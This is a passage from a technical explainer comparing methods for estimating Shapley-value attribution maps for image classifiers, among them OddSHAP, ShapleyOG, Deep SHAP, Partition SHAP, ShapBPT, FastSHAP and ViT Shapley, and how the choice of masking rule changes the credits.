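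Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, which is far more interaction terms than a few hundred evaluations can determine. The result on odd and even parts also shows that some of these terms would not improve the estimates. Under paired sampling, adding all the two-region terms to an additive fit does not change the estimated credits, and neither does adding all the four-region terms to a fit that already includes terms for up to three regions.

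### RegressionMSR and OddSHAP

RegressionMSR starts from the formula sorted by image. Maximum sample reuse (MSR) estimates this formula by averaging its terms over randomly drawn images, each divided by its probability of being drawn, so every image contributes to the estimate for every region. The estimates are unbiased (their errors average out to zero over many runs), but they vary widely between runs because MSR uses whole scores instead of differences between scores. If every logit in the dog game were 100 higher, the exact credits would stay the same, but the MSR estimates would be far noisier because the added 100s cancel only over many draws.

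Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, reduce this noise with a stand-in for the network. They fit a simpler function $f$ to the sampled scores, usually a collection of decision trees, whose Shapley values a computer can find exactly and quickly. They then apply MSR to what the trees got wrong. By linearity,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f),$$

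so the sum of the two results estimates the right quantity, and its scatter depends on the errors of the trees and no longer on the size of the scores.

If the same images are used to fit the trees and to correct them, the correction comes out too small, because the trees fit those images too closely. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample, correct each set of trees only on images it was not fitted to, and average the results. In tests on eight datasets, the error could be 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than with LeverageSHAP. With small samples, the tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP because the trees had too little data.

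OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, builds on the discovery that half of the game is irrelevant. It samples images in pairs and fits decision trees to the scores, as RegressionMSR does, but only to find out which groups of regions interact strongly. It then keeps groups with an odd number of members, and runs a regression on half the difference between the two scores of each pair. Each group $T$ has a term that equals 1 if an even number of its members are visible and −1 if an odd number are. If $\beta_T$ is the fitted coefficient, region $i$ gets

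$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

The dog game has four such groups: the three single regions and all three together. The single-region terms alone give the Banzhaf values, 3.25, 1.75 and 1.25. The three-region term has a coefficient of 1/8 and lowers each credit by 1/12, to exactly 19/6, 10/6 and 7/6.

OddSHAP allows one regression term for every ten evaluations. If the budget is less than ten times the number of regions, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees without correcting the trees' errors. For 50 superpixels, the threshold is 500 evaluations, the top of the range recommended in SHAP's ResNet50 example.

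### Sixteen patches of an image

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They divided photographs from ImageNet into a four-by-four grid, evaluated all 65,536 coalitions to get exact values, and limited the estimators to 1,705 evaluations, or 2.6 percent of the total. The table shows the mean squared error over 30 predictions, in units of $10^{-5}$.

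| Estimator | Average | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation sampling | 12 | 9.1 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| PolySHAP, groups of up to three | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| RegressionMSR | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 0.86 |

Permutation sampling would need about twelve times the budget, or some 20,000 evaluations, to match RegressionMSR under the square-root law. The difference comes from the estimator alone, because the network and the game are unchanged. RegressionMSR and OddSHAP are practically tied here, with one ahead on the average and the other on the median. OddSHAP's clear wins came on larger games built from tabular data. PolySHAP was no more accurate than LeverageSHAP, probably because 1,705 evaluations are too few to estimate nearly 700 terms accurately.

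Another method in the same test uses a fixed design of coalitions that assumes groups of five or more players never interact. It beat every other method with a comparable budget on most of the models made of decision trees. On the vision transformer, however, its average error was 53 in the table's units, more than four times that of permutation sampling. Image patches evidently do interact in large groups inside a deep network, so a sampler that performs well on tree models may not perform well on images.

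### Letting earlier results choose the next image

All these methods choose their images without using the scores already collected. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses those scores to guide the choice. It starts with the covered image, the full image, each region alone and each region missing, which makes 34 images for 16 patches. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of every untried coalition and the uncertainty of each estimate. The model assumes that coalitions have similar scores if they differ in few regions, and that some regions matter more than others. ShapleyOG then picks the pair of complementary images that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, runs the network on both, updates the model and repeats.

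Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 games with 13 to 111 players. Averaged over the games, it had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP, the next best method. Three of the games come from explaining image networks. ShapleyOG almost always ranked first on a ResNet18 with 14 superpixels, and its average rank was between 1.2 and 2.0 on a vision transformer with 16 patches. On DINOv2, another image network, its average rank was between 1.8 and 2.5, so other methods often beat it there.

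The selection takes computing time. When the network took 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time. A machine that processes a thousand images a second takes only 0.001 seconds per evaluation if the removed parts of the image are replaced with plain grey. It takes 0.1 seconds if each coalition requires an average over 100 background images.

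Each comparison above comes from the developers of the method that won or shared the lead in it. R. Teal Witter is an author of LeverageSHAP, PolySHAP, RegressionMSR, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG. Scoring against exact values leaves little room for favouritism, but the developers chose the games and the budgets.

### Standard errors and when to stop

A benchmark gives little information about the error of one particular map, so the estimator has to provide an uncertainty for each map. With permutation sampling, the standard error of a region's estimate is easy to compute. It is the standard deviation of the region's marginal contributions over the sampled orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders, and it measures the typical distance between the estimate and the exact value. With paired sampling, the average over an order and its reverse counts as one observation.

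The error of Kernel SHAP is harder to work out because one regression produces all the credits. Covert and Lee conjectured in 2021 that it also follows the square-root law. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this and derived a formula for the standard errors, which can be computed from the same sample that produced the credits. They checked the formula on a four-player game by repeating the estimate 1,000 times, and it matched the observed scatter when each estimate used at least 256 draws. This is an easy test because four players have only 14 coalitions between the empty and the full one, so 256 draws cover most of them many times over, which no sample from a photograph can do.

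A standard error computed from a few orders can be badly misleading. If permutation sampling draws B, G, H and G, B, H in the dog game, the head adds 2 both times, so the standard error is zero even though the estimate is off by 1.17. With 50 superpixels, 500 model evaluations allow about five pairs of orders, so each region's standard error would be based on five numbers.

Standard errors also tell an estimator when to stop. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, stop once

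$$\max_i \sigma_i<\varepsilon\,\bigl(\max_i\phi_i-\min_i\phi_i\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard error of region $i$'s credit and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance such as 0.025. In the dog game the credits span 2 logit points, so the largest standard error would have to fall below 0.05. On average that takes 323 independent orders, or 23 pairs. The rule suits a reader who wants the overall pattern of a map. It does not settle the order of two regions whose credits are nearly equal, and insertion and deletion scores depend on that order.

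SIM-Shapley is a version of Kernel SHAP that works through small batches of coalitions and blends each batch's result with the running estimate. On four tabular datasets, it cut computing time by up to 85 percent, and its results correlated closely with those of the older methods. Its theoretical support is weaker, because the proof of fast convergence assumes an unlimited number of coalitions in every batch, in which case a single Kernel SHAP fit would already be exact. The stopping rule, as Fan and colleagues apply it, can also end the calculation too early. They divide by the square root of the number of batches, as one would for an average of independent results, but the algorithm returns the latest blended estimate, whose scatter does not keep shrinking that way.

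ShapleyOG calculates an uncertainty for each credit directly from its statistical model, so the accuracy of that uncertainty depends on the model's assumptions about which coalitions have similar scores. Estimators that return the Shapley values of fitted trees without a correction are harder to check. Their error includes a bias that stays the same from run to run, so repeated runs can give nearly the same wrong answer.

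### Few players, and one game at a time

The image tests use 14 to 16 players because checking an estimate requires the exact values. The larger games in these benchmarks mostly explain decision trees, for which a fast exact algorithm exists. Nobody can run the same check on a deep network with 50 superpixels, let alone the 196 patches of a 14-by-14 grid. The transformer test also allowed more than 100 evaluations per patch, while the code in SHAP's ResNet50 example uses 100 for a whole photograph. At 100 per patch, the 196-patch grid would need nearly 20,000 evaluations. Owen values and trained explainer networks are faster alternatives.

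The claim that sampling error can be measured and reduced is well supported for small games. It is a reasonable extrapolation for ordinary maps, but how much those maps differ between repeated runs should be measured directly.

Better sampling also addresses only one source of disagreement, because every estimator here works with a fixed value function. Two analysts who use the same replacement rule with different background sets of 100 images are estimating the Shapley values of two different games, and drawing more coalitions does not reduce the difference between those games.

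## Faster approximations made for deep networks and images

The samplers in the previous section need only the scores of masked images, and their estimates approach the exact Shapley values as the number of network evaluations grows. For a photograph with 196 patches, getting close can take hundreds of thousands of evaluations. Faster methods use information that the samplers do not: the network's internal layers, the layout of the picture, or patterns that a second network can learn from thousands of other pictures. Some of them explain an image in well under a second, but they introduce an error that is the same on every run, so repeating the calculation does not reveal it.

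### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee built Deep SHAP on DeepLIFT, which works with multipliers. A multiplier is the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input when the reference image is replaced with the photograph. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For an activation function $g$ whose input goes from $z'$ to $z$, the multiplier is $(g(z)-g(z'))/(z-z')$, the slope of the line between the two points on the graph of $g$.

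Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives in the chain rule of calculus. If pixel $i$ affects the class score $f$ through the neurons $y_1, y_2, \dots$, then

$$m_{i\to f}=\sum_j m_{i\to y_j}\,m_{y_j\to f},\qquad \phi_i\approx m_{i\to f}\,(x_i-x'_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's value in the image and $x'_i$ its value in the reference. The computer starts at the class score and works backwards, so one pass gives the credits of all the pixels.

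Deep SHAP derives each component's multiplier from that component's Shapley values, whereas DeepLIFT used rules of thumb. In max pooling, for example, a unit passes on the largest of several neighbouring inputs. With inputs of 5, 4 and 0 and a reference of zeros, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, while an ordinary derivative would give all 5 to the largest input. Lundberg and Lee compute these values by sorting the inputs, which takes on the order of $M^2$ steps for $M$ inputs instead of $M2^M$.

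Each component is then exact, but combining them introduces error. Take a neuron that outputs $\max(0,\,2a+b-1)$, with $a$ and $b$ both 1 in the image and both 0 in the reference. The sum inside goes from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier of the activation function is 2/3. Deep SHAP therefore gives $2\times 2/3=4/3$ to $a$ and 2/3 to $b$. To get the exact values, compare the outputs, which are 1 with $a$ alone, 0 with $b$ alone, and 2 with both. Depending on the order, $a$ adds 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, and $b$ gets the remaining 0.5. Deep SHAP's credits have the right total and ranking, but each is off by 0.17 on every run. The error arises because the chain rule applies the slope of 2/3 to every coalition, while the true slope is 1/2 when $a$ enters first and 1 when $b$ then follows.

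Lundberg and Lee's derivation assumes independent features and a linear network, for which a single reference, the average image, is enough. SHAP's software instead uses each image in a background set as the reference in turn and averages the credits. The two approaches can differ because deep networks are not linear. If the sum inside the neuron is −1 for one background image and 3 for another, the outputs are 0 and 3, which average 1.5, but the average of the two images gives a sum of 1 and an output of 1. Averaging over references gives the correct base value for a game that fills hidden parts from a random background image, but it removes the slope errors only if they cancel.

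In *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), Deep SHAP took about 0.36 seconds to explain each of 1,000 photographs classified by a ResNet-50, while Kernel SHAP took about 65 seconds. However, Deep SHAP needs access to the network's layers and a rule for each type of layer. The SHAP software gained its rules for selu, a standard activation function, only in 2024 (*Release notes*, 2026), but Kernel SHAP could already explain networks that used selu because it doesn't need such rules.

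### Gradient SHAP and the Aumann–Shapley value

Deep SHAP uses one slope for the whole way from the reference to the image. Gradient SHAP, also known as expected gradients, measures slopes at random points in between. It draws an image $x'$ from the background set and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then blends the two pictures so that the photograph has weight $\alpha$. A backward pass gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel of the blend. Gradient SHAP multiplies each derivative by the difference between the photograph's pixel and the background's, and averages over many draws:

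$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\right].$$

With a single reference, the average over $\alpha$ is an older method, integrated gradients.

The formula comes from a game with infinitely many small players. Suppose we cut each pixel's change from background to photograph into a thousand slices and add all the slices in random order. Once we have added 30 percent of them, nearly every pixel is about 30 percent of the way to its final value. Almost every order therefore follows the straight line from background to photograph, and a pixel's total credit is the sum of its small effects along that line. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out this value for games with a continuum of players.

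The Aumann–Shapley value satisfies axioms much like the original ones, but it describes a different game. In a Shapley game the network runs on images with some regions hidden, while in the Aumann–Shapley game it runs on blends of the image and the baseline, with every pixel present to the same degree. For the neuron above, the sum along the line is $3\alpha-1$, so the output stays at 0 for the first third of the way and then rises with slopes of 2 and 1 in the two inputs. The credits are $2\times 2/3=4/3$ and 2/3. Deep SHAP gives the same credits, and both methods differ from the exact Shapley values of 1.5 and 0.5. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP usually differ in networks with several layers, but the example shows that agreement between them is poor evidence that either is close to the Shapley values.

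Gradient SHAP also has sampling noise. In the example, a draw with $\alpha$ below one third gives both inputs zero credit, and any other draw gives them 2 and 1, which sum to 3 instead of 2. The sum of the averaged credits is therefore a rough check on whether there are enough draws. This check doesn't work for permutation sampling, because its credits always sum to the correct total. With 20 draws, $a$'s credit typically differs from its expected value of 4/3 by about 0.21. More draws would shrink this error but not the gap of 0.17 between 4/3 and 1.5.

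SHAP's software uses 20 draws by default, and Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) kept that setting when they compared image explainers in *ShapBPT*. They also discarded the signs of the credits because the absolute values scored better. Without signs, the credits in a map no longer add up to the class score, and a reader cannot tell whether a region counted for or against the class.

Each draw takes a forward and a backward pass. The backward pass covers all the pixels at once, so pixel-level detail takes no extra computation, but each extra class needs its own backward pass. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, ran integrated gradients with ten samples per image. It took 1.2 seconds for a dataset with ten classes and 5.0 seconds for one with 37.

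### Partition SHAP and Owen values

SHAP's own examples for ImageNet photographs use Partition SHAP, which returns to masked images but allows only some of the orders in which pixels can enter. The software cuts the picture in half across its longer side, cuts each half the same way, and continues towards single pixels, producing a tree of rectangles. Once any part of a rectangle has entered, the rest must enter before anything outside it can. The Owen value is the average marginal contribution over the orders that obey this rule. Guillermo Owen introduced it in 1977 for games whose players have formed unions beforehand.

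In the dog game, a tree that groups the head with the body allows the grass to come before both or after both, but never between them. This leaves four of the six orders, and the head's average is 3.25. The other groupings leave other orders:

| Grouped first | Head | Body | Grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head and body | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Body and grass | 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Head and grass | 3.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
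| No groups (exact Shapley values) | 3.17 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

These rows contain no sampling error. Each order obeys exactly two of the three trees, so the average of the first three rows is the exact Shapley value. Choosing one tree is therefore like sampling only a few of the orders, except that the same orders are left out on every run.

In terms of the team games, the rows differ only in how they split the −1 that belongs to all three regions together. If the tree groups head and body, the grass gets half of it and the head and body get a quarter each, whereas the Shapley value gives each region a third. An effect that involves just two regions splits evenly under every tree, because each of the two comes first in half of the allowed orders. Owen values therefore equal Shapley values whenever no three regions interact. According to SHAP's documentation, they are also equal for linear models.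 The patches in the previous section's vision transformer test seemed to interact in large groups, so Owen and Shapley values are likely to differ somewhat for deep networks.

The documentation presents the grouping as an advantage. A group's total credit is what it would get as a single player, so it does not depend on how the network responds to pictures that show only half of the group. If head and body form a group, their total of 5 comes only from pictures with a whole dog or no dog. This would be a benefit if the groups were objects, but with a grid of rectangles, the first cut may separate the dog's head from its body.

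### Splitting the picture where the credit is

Rashid and colleagues write the calculation as a recursion, which they say they could not find in the published literature. Let $T$ be a region that splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, let pixel $i$ lie in $T_1$, and let $Q$ be the part of the picture outside $T$ that is already visible. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1).$$

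The two terms cover the cases where $T_1$ enters before $T_2$ and where it enters after. When the splitting stops at a region $T$, the method divides the region's marginal contribution $v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$ evenly among its pixels.

A split takes two evaluations, one with $T_1$ added to $Q$ and one with $T_2$ added. Each further level doubles both the number of regions and the number of backgrounds $Q$ for each region, so it takes four times as many evaluations as the level before. Including the covered and the full image, three complete levels take 44 evaluations, four take 172 and five take 684. Four levels produce sixteen regions, for which exact Shapley values would need 65,536 evaluations. Going down to every pixel of a 224-by-224 photograph would take about 1.7 billion evaluations, or 19 days at a thousand images a second.

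Partition SHAP therefore has to stop early, so the order in which it splits regions affects the result. Rashid and colleagues write that it always splits the region with the largest total credit next, but their pseudocode chooses by a region's weight in the average, which favours large regions over small ones. In the dog game with head and body grouped, the first split gives 5 to the dog and 1 to the grass. If the algorithm stops there, the dog's credit is spread evenly over its pixels. If the head covers a fifth of those pixels, it gets 1 and the body gets 4, almost the reverse of the values after one more level. Splitting by total credit can also miss a region whose parts cancel out. A rectangle with a strong positive half and an equally strong negative half has a total near zero, so the algorithm may leave it as one pale block.

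SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 evaluations "to get explanations with sufficient granularity for the super pixels", so this is advice about detail. If the splits were spread evenly, 500 evaluations would complete four levels, down to squares of 56 by 56 pixels, and about two thirds of the fifth. The example shows a run with 100 evaluations and then one with 5,000, although the comments in the code say 500 for both. The short run fills hidden parts by inpainting and the long one by blurring, which is much faster. With blurring, 5,000 evaluations per image took 17 seconds for two images, while the run with 100 took 10 seconds. Because the two runs differ in both budget and replacement rule, a reader cannot tell from the maps how much the extra evaluations changed.

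The advice is still in the documentation, but the software keeps changing. SHAP's release notes list 0.52.0, from May 2026, as the newest version. Version 0.48.0, from June 2025, added an option to compute Winter values, which extend Owen's idea to groups nested within groups.

### ShapBPT: a tree that follows the picture

A rectangular grid takes many cuts to isolate a dog, and each level of cuts costs four times as much as the one before. ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, keeps the recursion but builds the tree from the photograph itself. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance

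$$\text{distance}=(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

where all three quantities refer to the merged region and the first is a sum over the colour channels. The merging ends when one region covers the whole picture. In the photograph of a brown dog on a lawn, patches of similar green merge early because their colour range stays small, while dog and lawn merge late. Read from the top, the tree then separates the dog from the lawn in its first few splits. The area term keeps the tree balanced, since it makes large regions expensive to merge.

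ShapBPT assumes that pixels of similar colour in a compact region have similar Shapley values. If they do, spreading a region's credit evenly over its pixels introduces little error. The assumption would fail for a network that responds to a faint texture within a uniformly brown coat. It would also fail for a white dog on snow, where the tree has no colour border along which to separate the dog from the background.

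Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the rectangular tree, LIME and several gradient methods in seven experiments, each with 274 to 621 images. The models included a ResNet50, two vision transformers, an object detector, a classifier of facial attributes and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. They evaluated the maps with insertion and deletion scores and with two scores for overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Both overlap scores use intersection over union, which is the area shared by the outline and the map's top pixels, divided by the total area they cover. One score is the best overlap for any number of top pixels, and the other is the average over all numbers.

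Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT did better than the rectangular tree and the other methods, and it beat most of them with only 100 evaluations. On the ResNet50, however, the rectangular tree had a slightly better insertion score, and GradCAM matched ShapBPT on overlap. Most of ShapBPT's gain comes from following colour borders. When Rashid and colleagues removed the colour term from the distance, the best overlap fell by 24 percent and the average overlap by 13 percent, while removing the perimeter term lowered each by less than 4 percent.

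GradCAM is a class activation mapping method. These methods weight and combine the feature maps of a late layer, each showing where the network has detected some pattern, into one blurry map for a class. GradCAM computes the weights from gradients. Some newer variants use Shapley values instead, but their players are parts of the late layer rather than parts of the photograph, so the credits measure something different from those in a SHAP map.

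Overlap with an object's outline is a poor test of an explanation when the network relies on the background, such as a lawn. Rashid and colleagues accept that the network may not follow the outline but argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, since all methods face the same conditions. However, overlap scores reward crisp outlines, which a tree that follows colour borders will produce even where the credit is wrong.

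One of the seven experiments avoids the problem by replacing the network with a formula. The score is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the exact Shapley value is the same for every pixel of the object and zero for every other pixel. ShapBPT again beat the rectangular tree at every budget compared, and the rectangular tree needed a much larger budget for similar results. Because this game is linear, both trees would give the exact Shapley values if the splitting continued to the last pixel. The difference therefore comes entirely from stopping early, which is good evidence that ShapBPT reaches a useful level of detail sooner. But a linear game cannot show how far Owen values are from Shapley values in a real network, where regions interact.

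Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four photographs, from most to least helpful for understanding the prediction. The students had a technical background in machine learning but did not know the explanation methods well.

| Map | Ranked first | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
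| Rectangular tree | 6% | 3.24 |

The preference over the rectangular tree is clear, with a p-value of 0.00008. The p-values against GradCAM and LIME are 0.079 and 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The students said they liked the clear and crisp presentation. They could not know what the network had used, so the study measures how the maps look to readers, not whether they are right.

### FastSHAP

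Every method so far starts afresh with each photograph. FastSHAP trains a second network, the explainer, which takes a photograph and outputs the credits of all its regions in a single pass. The obvious way to train it would be to show it thousands of photographs with their exact Shapley values, but nobody can compute those. Jethani and colleagues got around this with the regression behind Kernel SHAP, whose best fit is the Shapley value. The explainer, with weights $\theta$, minimises

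$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y,S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Each training step draws a photograph $x$, a class $y$ and a coalition $S$, with the coalition's probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. It runs the classifier on the masked image, compares the score with the sum of the explainer's credits for the visible regions, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the difference. With only the head visible in the dog photograph, the step moves the head's credit towards 4. With the head and grass visible, it moves the sum of their credits towards 5. No set of credits matches the scores for all the coalitions, so the explainer can only learn the best overall fit. With unlimited training data, an explainer flexible enough to find that fit for every photograph would produce exact Shapley values.

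The credits must also add up to the right total, which can be ensured by spreading any shortfall evenly across the regions. If the explainer outputs 3, 2 and 0.4 for the dog game, the sum is 0.6 short, so each region gets another 0.2. This raises the grass to 0.6, still only about half of its true 1.17. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction always brings the credits closer to the Shapley values. They left it out of their image experiments, so the credits in those maps may not add up to the class score.

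On photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they divided each picture into 196 squares and measured how often the predicted class survived as they removed or revealed the top-ranked squares. A separately trained network made the predictions for the incomplete pictures. The averages over 1,000 photographs were:

| Method | Removing (lower is better) | Revealing (higher is better) | Time for 1,000 maps |
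| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 2.4 seconds |
| Kernel SHAP, same game | 0.61 | 0.82 | 9.8 hours |
| Kernel SHAP, hidden squares set to zero | 0.68 | 0.77 | 18 hours |
| Deep SHAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.73 | 55 seconds |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | 18 seconds |

FastSHAP's time excludes almost two and a half hours of training. With training included, FastSHAP takes less total time than the slower version of Kernel SHAP after about 135 photographs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny images, training took eleven and a half hours, and FastSHAP became faster overall after about 1,500 images.

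FastSHAP and Kernel SHAP, the methods in the first two rows, estimate the Shapley values of the same game, which uses a surrogate, a version of the classifier trained further on masked images. If both estimates were exact, their scores would be identical. But FastSHAP scores better on the removal test and Kernel SHAP on the revealing test, so at least one of them must be some way off. Jethani and colleagues, who ran Kernel SHAP with the software's default budget, describe its maps as noisy. They checked accuracy directly only on tabular data with 12 to 96 features, where Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match FastSHAP on three datasets and the best sampler needed 200 to 500.

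### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues did check accuracy on an image network. Their method, ViT Shapley, applies the FastSHAP loss to vision transformers with 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers, and mixes information between tokens through attention. The software can therefore hide a patch without replacing it, by setting other tokens' attention to it to zero. Covert and colleagues also trained the classifier further with random patches hidden, because its predictions otherwise drifted when many were missing.

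The explainer is a vision transformer that starts as a copy of the retrained classifier, because that network already contains features for recognising objects. Covert and colleagues replaced the final classification step with one more attention block and three ordinary layers, which turn each patch's token into one credit per class. They also added a last step to correct the credits so that they add up to the required total. Training took 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 hours for MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Once trained, the explainer takes about 10 milliseconds to produce a map for all classes.

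ViT Shapley's error was measured against Kernel SHAP, which was run on 100 Imagenette photographs until its estimates settled. Even with paired sampling, this took 30 minutes to two hours per photograph, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million model evaluations. The correlation between ViT Shapley's credits and these near-exact ones was almost 0.8 for the photograph's true class and almost 0.7 on average for the other classes. Standard Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to do as well, and paired Kernel SHAP needed about 40,000.

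These numbers also show how many evaluations Kernel SHAP needs. A budget of 20,000, about 100 per patch, is half of what the paired version needed to reach a correlation of 0.8. Maps with 196 patches and only a few thousand evaluations must be even less accurate. The newer samplers might do better, but Covert and colleagues' test predates them.

With a correlation of 0.8, ViT Shapley's credits account for only about 64 percent of the variation in the near-exact ones. Covert and colleagues found the two kinds of map nearly identical in a few side-by-side examples, so visual comparison is a poor way to detect such errors. Insertion scores for the true class also differ little, at 0.990 for the near-exact values, 0.985 for ViT Shapley and 0.951 for a random ranking of the patches. Deletion scores differ more, at 0.589, 0.691 and 0.951 respectively. For the other classes, where the exact ranking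 should raise the probability most, the near-exact values had an insertion score of 0.158 and ViT Shapley 0.093, both far above the 0.023 of RISE, the next best method in the main comparison.

### Repeatable and wrong

FastSHAP and ViT Shapley use a trained explainer, so running either method twice on the same photograph produces identical maps. Those maps can still contain estimation error, which depends on the explainer's training data, its architecture and when training stopped. Averaging many runs reduces a sampler's error, but it can't reduce a trained explainer's error because every run gives the same map. To see that error vary, one would have to train the explainer again.

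Covert and colleagues offer a guarantee of a kind. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert\phi(x,y;\theta)-\phi^*(x,y)\bigr\rVert\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*)},$$

where $\phi^*$ are the exact Shapley values, $d$ is the number of patches, $H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that the exact values would have. That loss is not zero, since no credits fit every coalition. In the dog game it is 4/9. An explainer with a loss of 0.5 would be within 0.41 of the exact credits, but someone who did not know about the 4/9 could only conclude that it was within 1.22.

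Nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$ for a real network. Six explainer designs had losses between 4.318 and 4.351 on test images in Covert and colleagues' experiments, but we can't tell from this how much of the 4.318 was avoidable. Covert and colleagues recommend using the loss to choose between explainers, but not to measure their error.

The bound is also an average over photographs like those in the training data. An explainer could be accurate for typical dogs on lawns and still miss a cue that appears in very few training pictures, such as a marker in the corner, and an unusual map like this is often the one a user most needs. Covert and colleagues checked their explainer against a long run of a sampler, and a user can do the same on a few of the photographs that matter. This check also works for Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Partition SHAP, as long as the sampler uses the same players and replacement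 rule.

HarsanyiNet, an architecture from 2023, avoids the approximation by changing the classifier. It is named after Harsanyi interactions, the weights used to write any game as a sum of team games. Each unit in its special layers stands for one team of regions and stays at zero unless the whole team is visible. The class score is a weighted sum of these units, so the network can compute exact Shapley values in the same pass as the prediction by dividing each unit's contribution equally among the regions in its team. This works only for a network built that way from the start. Someone already using a ResNet50 would have to replace it, and the map would explain the new network, not the ResNet50.

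## The case that the choice of regions and replacement pixels decides the answer

Even exact Shapley values, such as those HarsanyiNet computes, depend on how regions are hidden. Some researchers think that the hiding method and the choice of regions to treat as players explain most of the disagreement between SHAP maps. If they are right, better estimators will leave most of that disagreement in place.

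In the dog game, for example, the table of logits assumed that hiding the grass removes it completely. Suppose the analyst blurs hidden regions instead. A blurred head no longer looks like a head, but a blurred lawn is still flat and green, and the network may still recognise it. If it does, every coalition in effect contains the grass. The fully blurred photograph scores 1, and revealing the head raises the score to 5, the body to 4, and both to 6. The grass never changes the score, so it gets 0. The head adds 4 if it enters before the body and 2 if it enters after, so it gets the average, 3. The body gets 2 by the same calculation.

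With complete removal, the credits were 3.17, 1.67 and 1.17, and the grass received a fifth of the total. In the other set of values it received nothing, even though the network is the same and both sets are exact and satisfy all four axioms.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several published ways of turning a model into a game. The results differed so much that Sundararajan and Najmi considered the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" for explanations. That goes too far, because the theorem still determines the credits once someone has chosen a game.

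### Five ways to hide a region

Write $f(x_S;\,r)$ for the class score of an image that shows the regions in $S$ and fills the hidden regions from another image $r$. The main replacement rules are then:

| Rule | $v(S)$ | What fills a hidden region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed colour | $f(x_S;\,c)$ | A flat patch of colour $c$ |
| Blur | $f(x_S;\,k*x)$ | The same region, smoothed by a filter $k$ |
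| Inpainting | $f(x_S;\,g(x_S))$ | An algorithm $g$'s guess from the visible pixels |
| Marginal sampling | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,f(x_S;\,x')$ | The same region of random background images $x'$ |
| Conditional sampling | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X=x\text{ on }S]$ | All contents that fit the visible pixels, weighted by how likely they are |

When a fixed colour replaces the hidden regions, the credits divide up the difference between the photograph's score and the score of a flat sheet of that colour. Sundararajan and Najmi favour this kind of game because a pixel that the network ignores always gets zero. But a region that already has the replacement colour also gets zero, even if the network relies on it. Many people choose black because they consider inputs near zero neutral. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, argue that black is still quite arbitrary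 when only part of the image is masked, or when the network adds constants to its sums.

Blurring compares the photograph with a coarse version of itself, so it measures what fine detail adds. It can help show whether the classifier needs the texture of the fur, but it doesn't work for anything that looks much the same when blurred, like the lawn.

Inpainting produces more natural pictures, and its credits measure what a region adds beyond what the algorithm could predict from the rest. A good algorithm may restore what the analyst wanted to hide. If it restores the missing half of the dog whenever the other half is visible, then the head alone, the body alone and the two together all score 5, or 6 with the grass. The exact credits become 2.5 for the head, 2.5 for the body and 1 for the grass.

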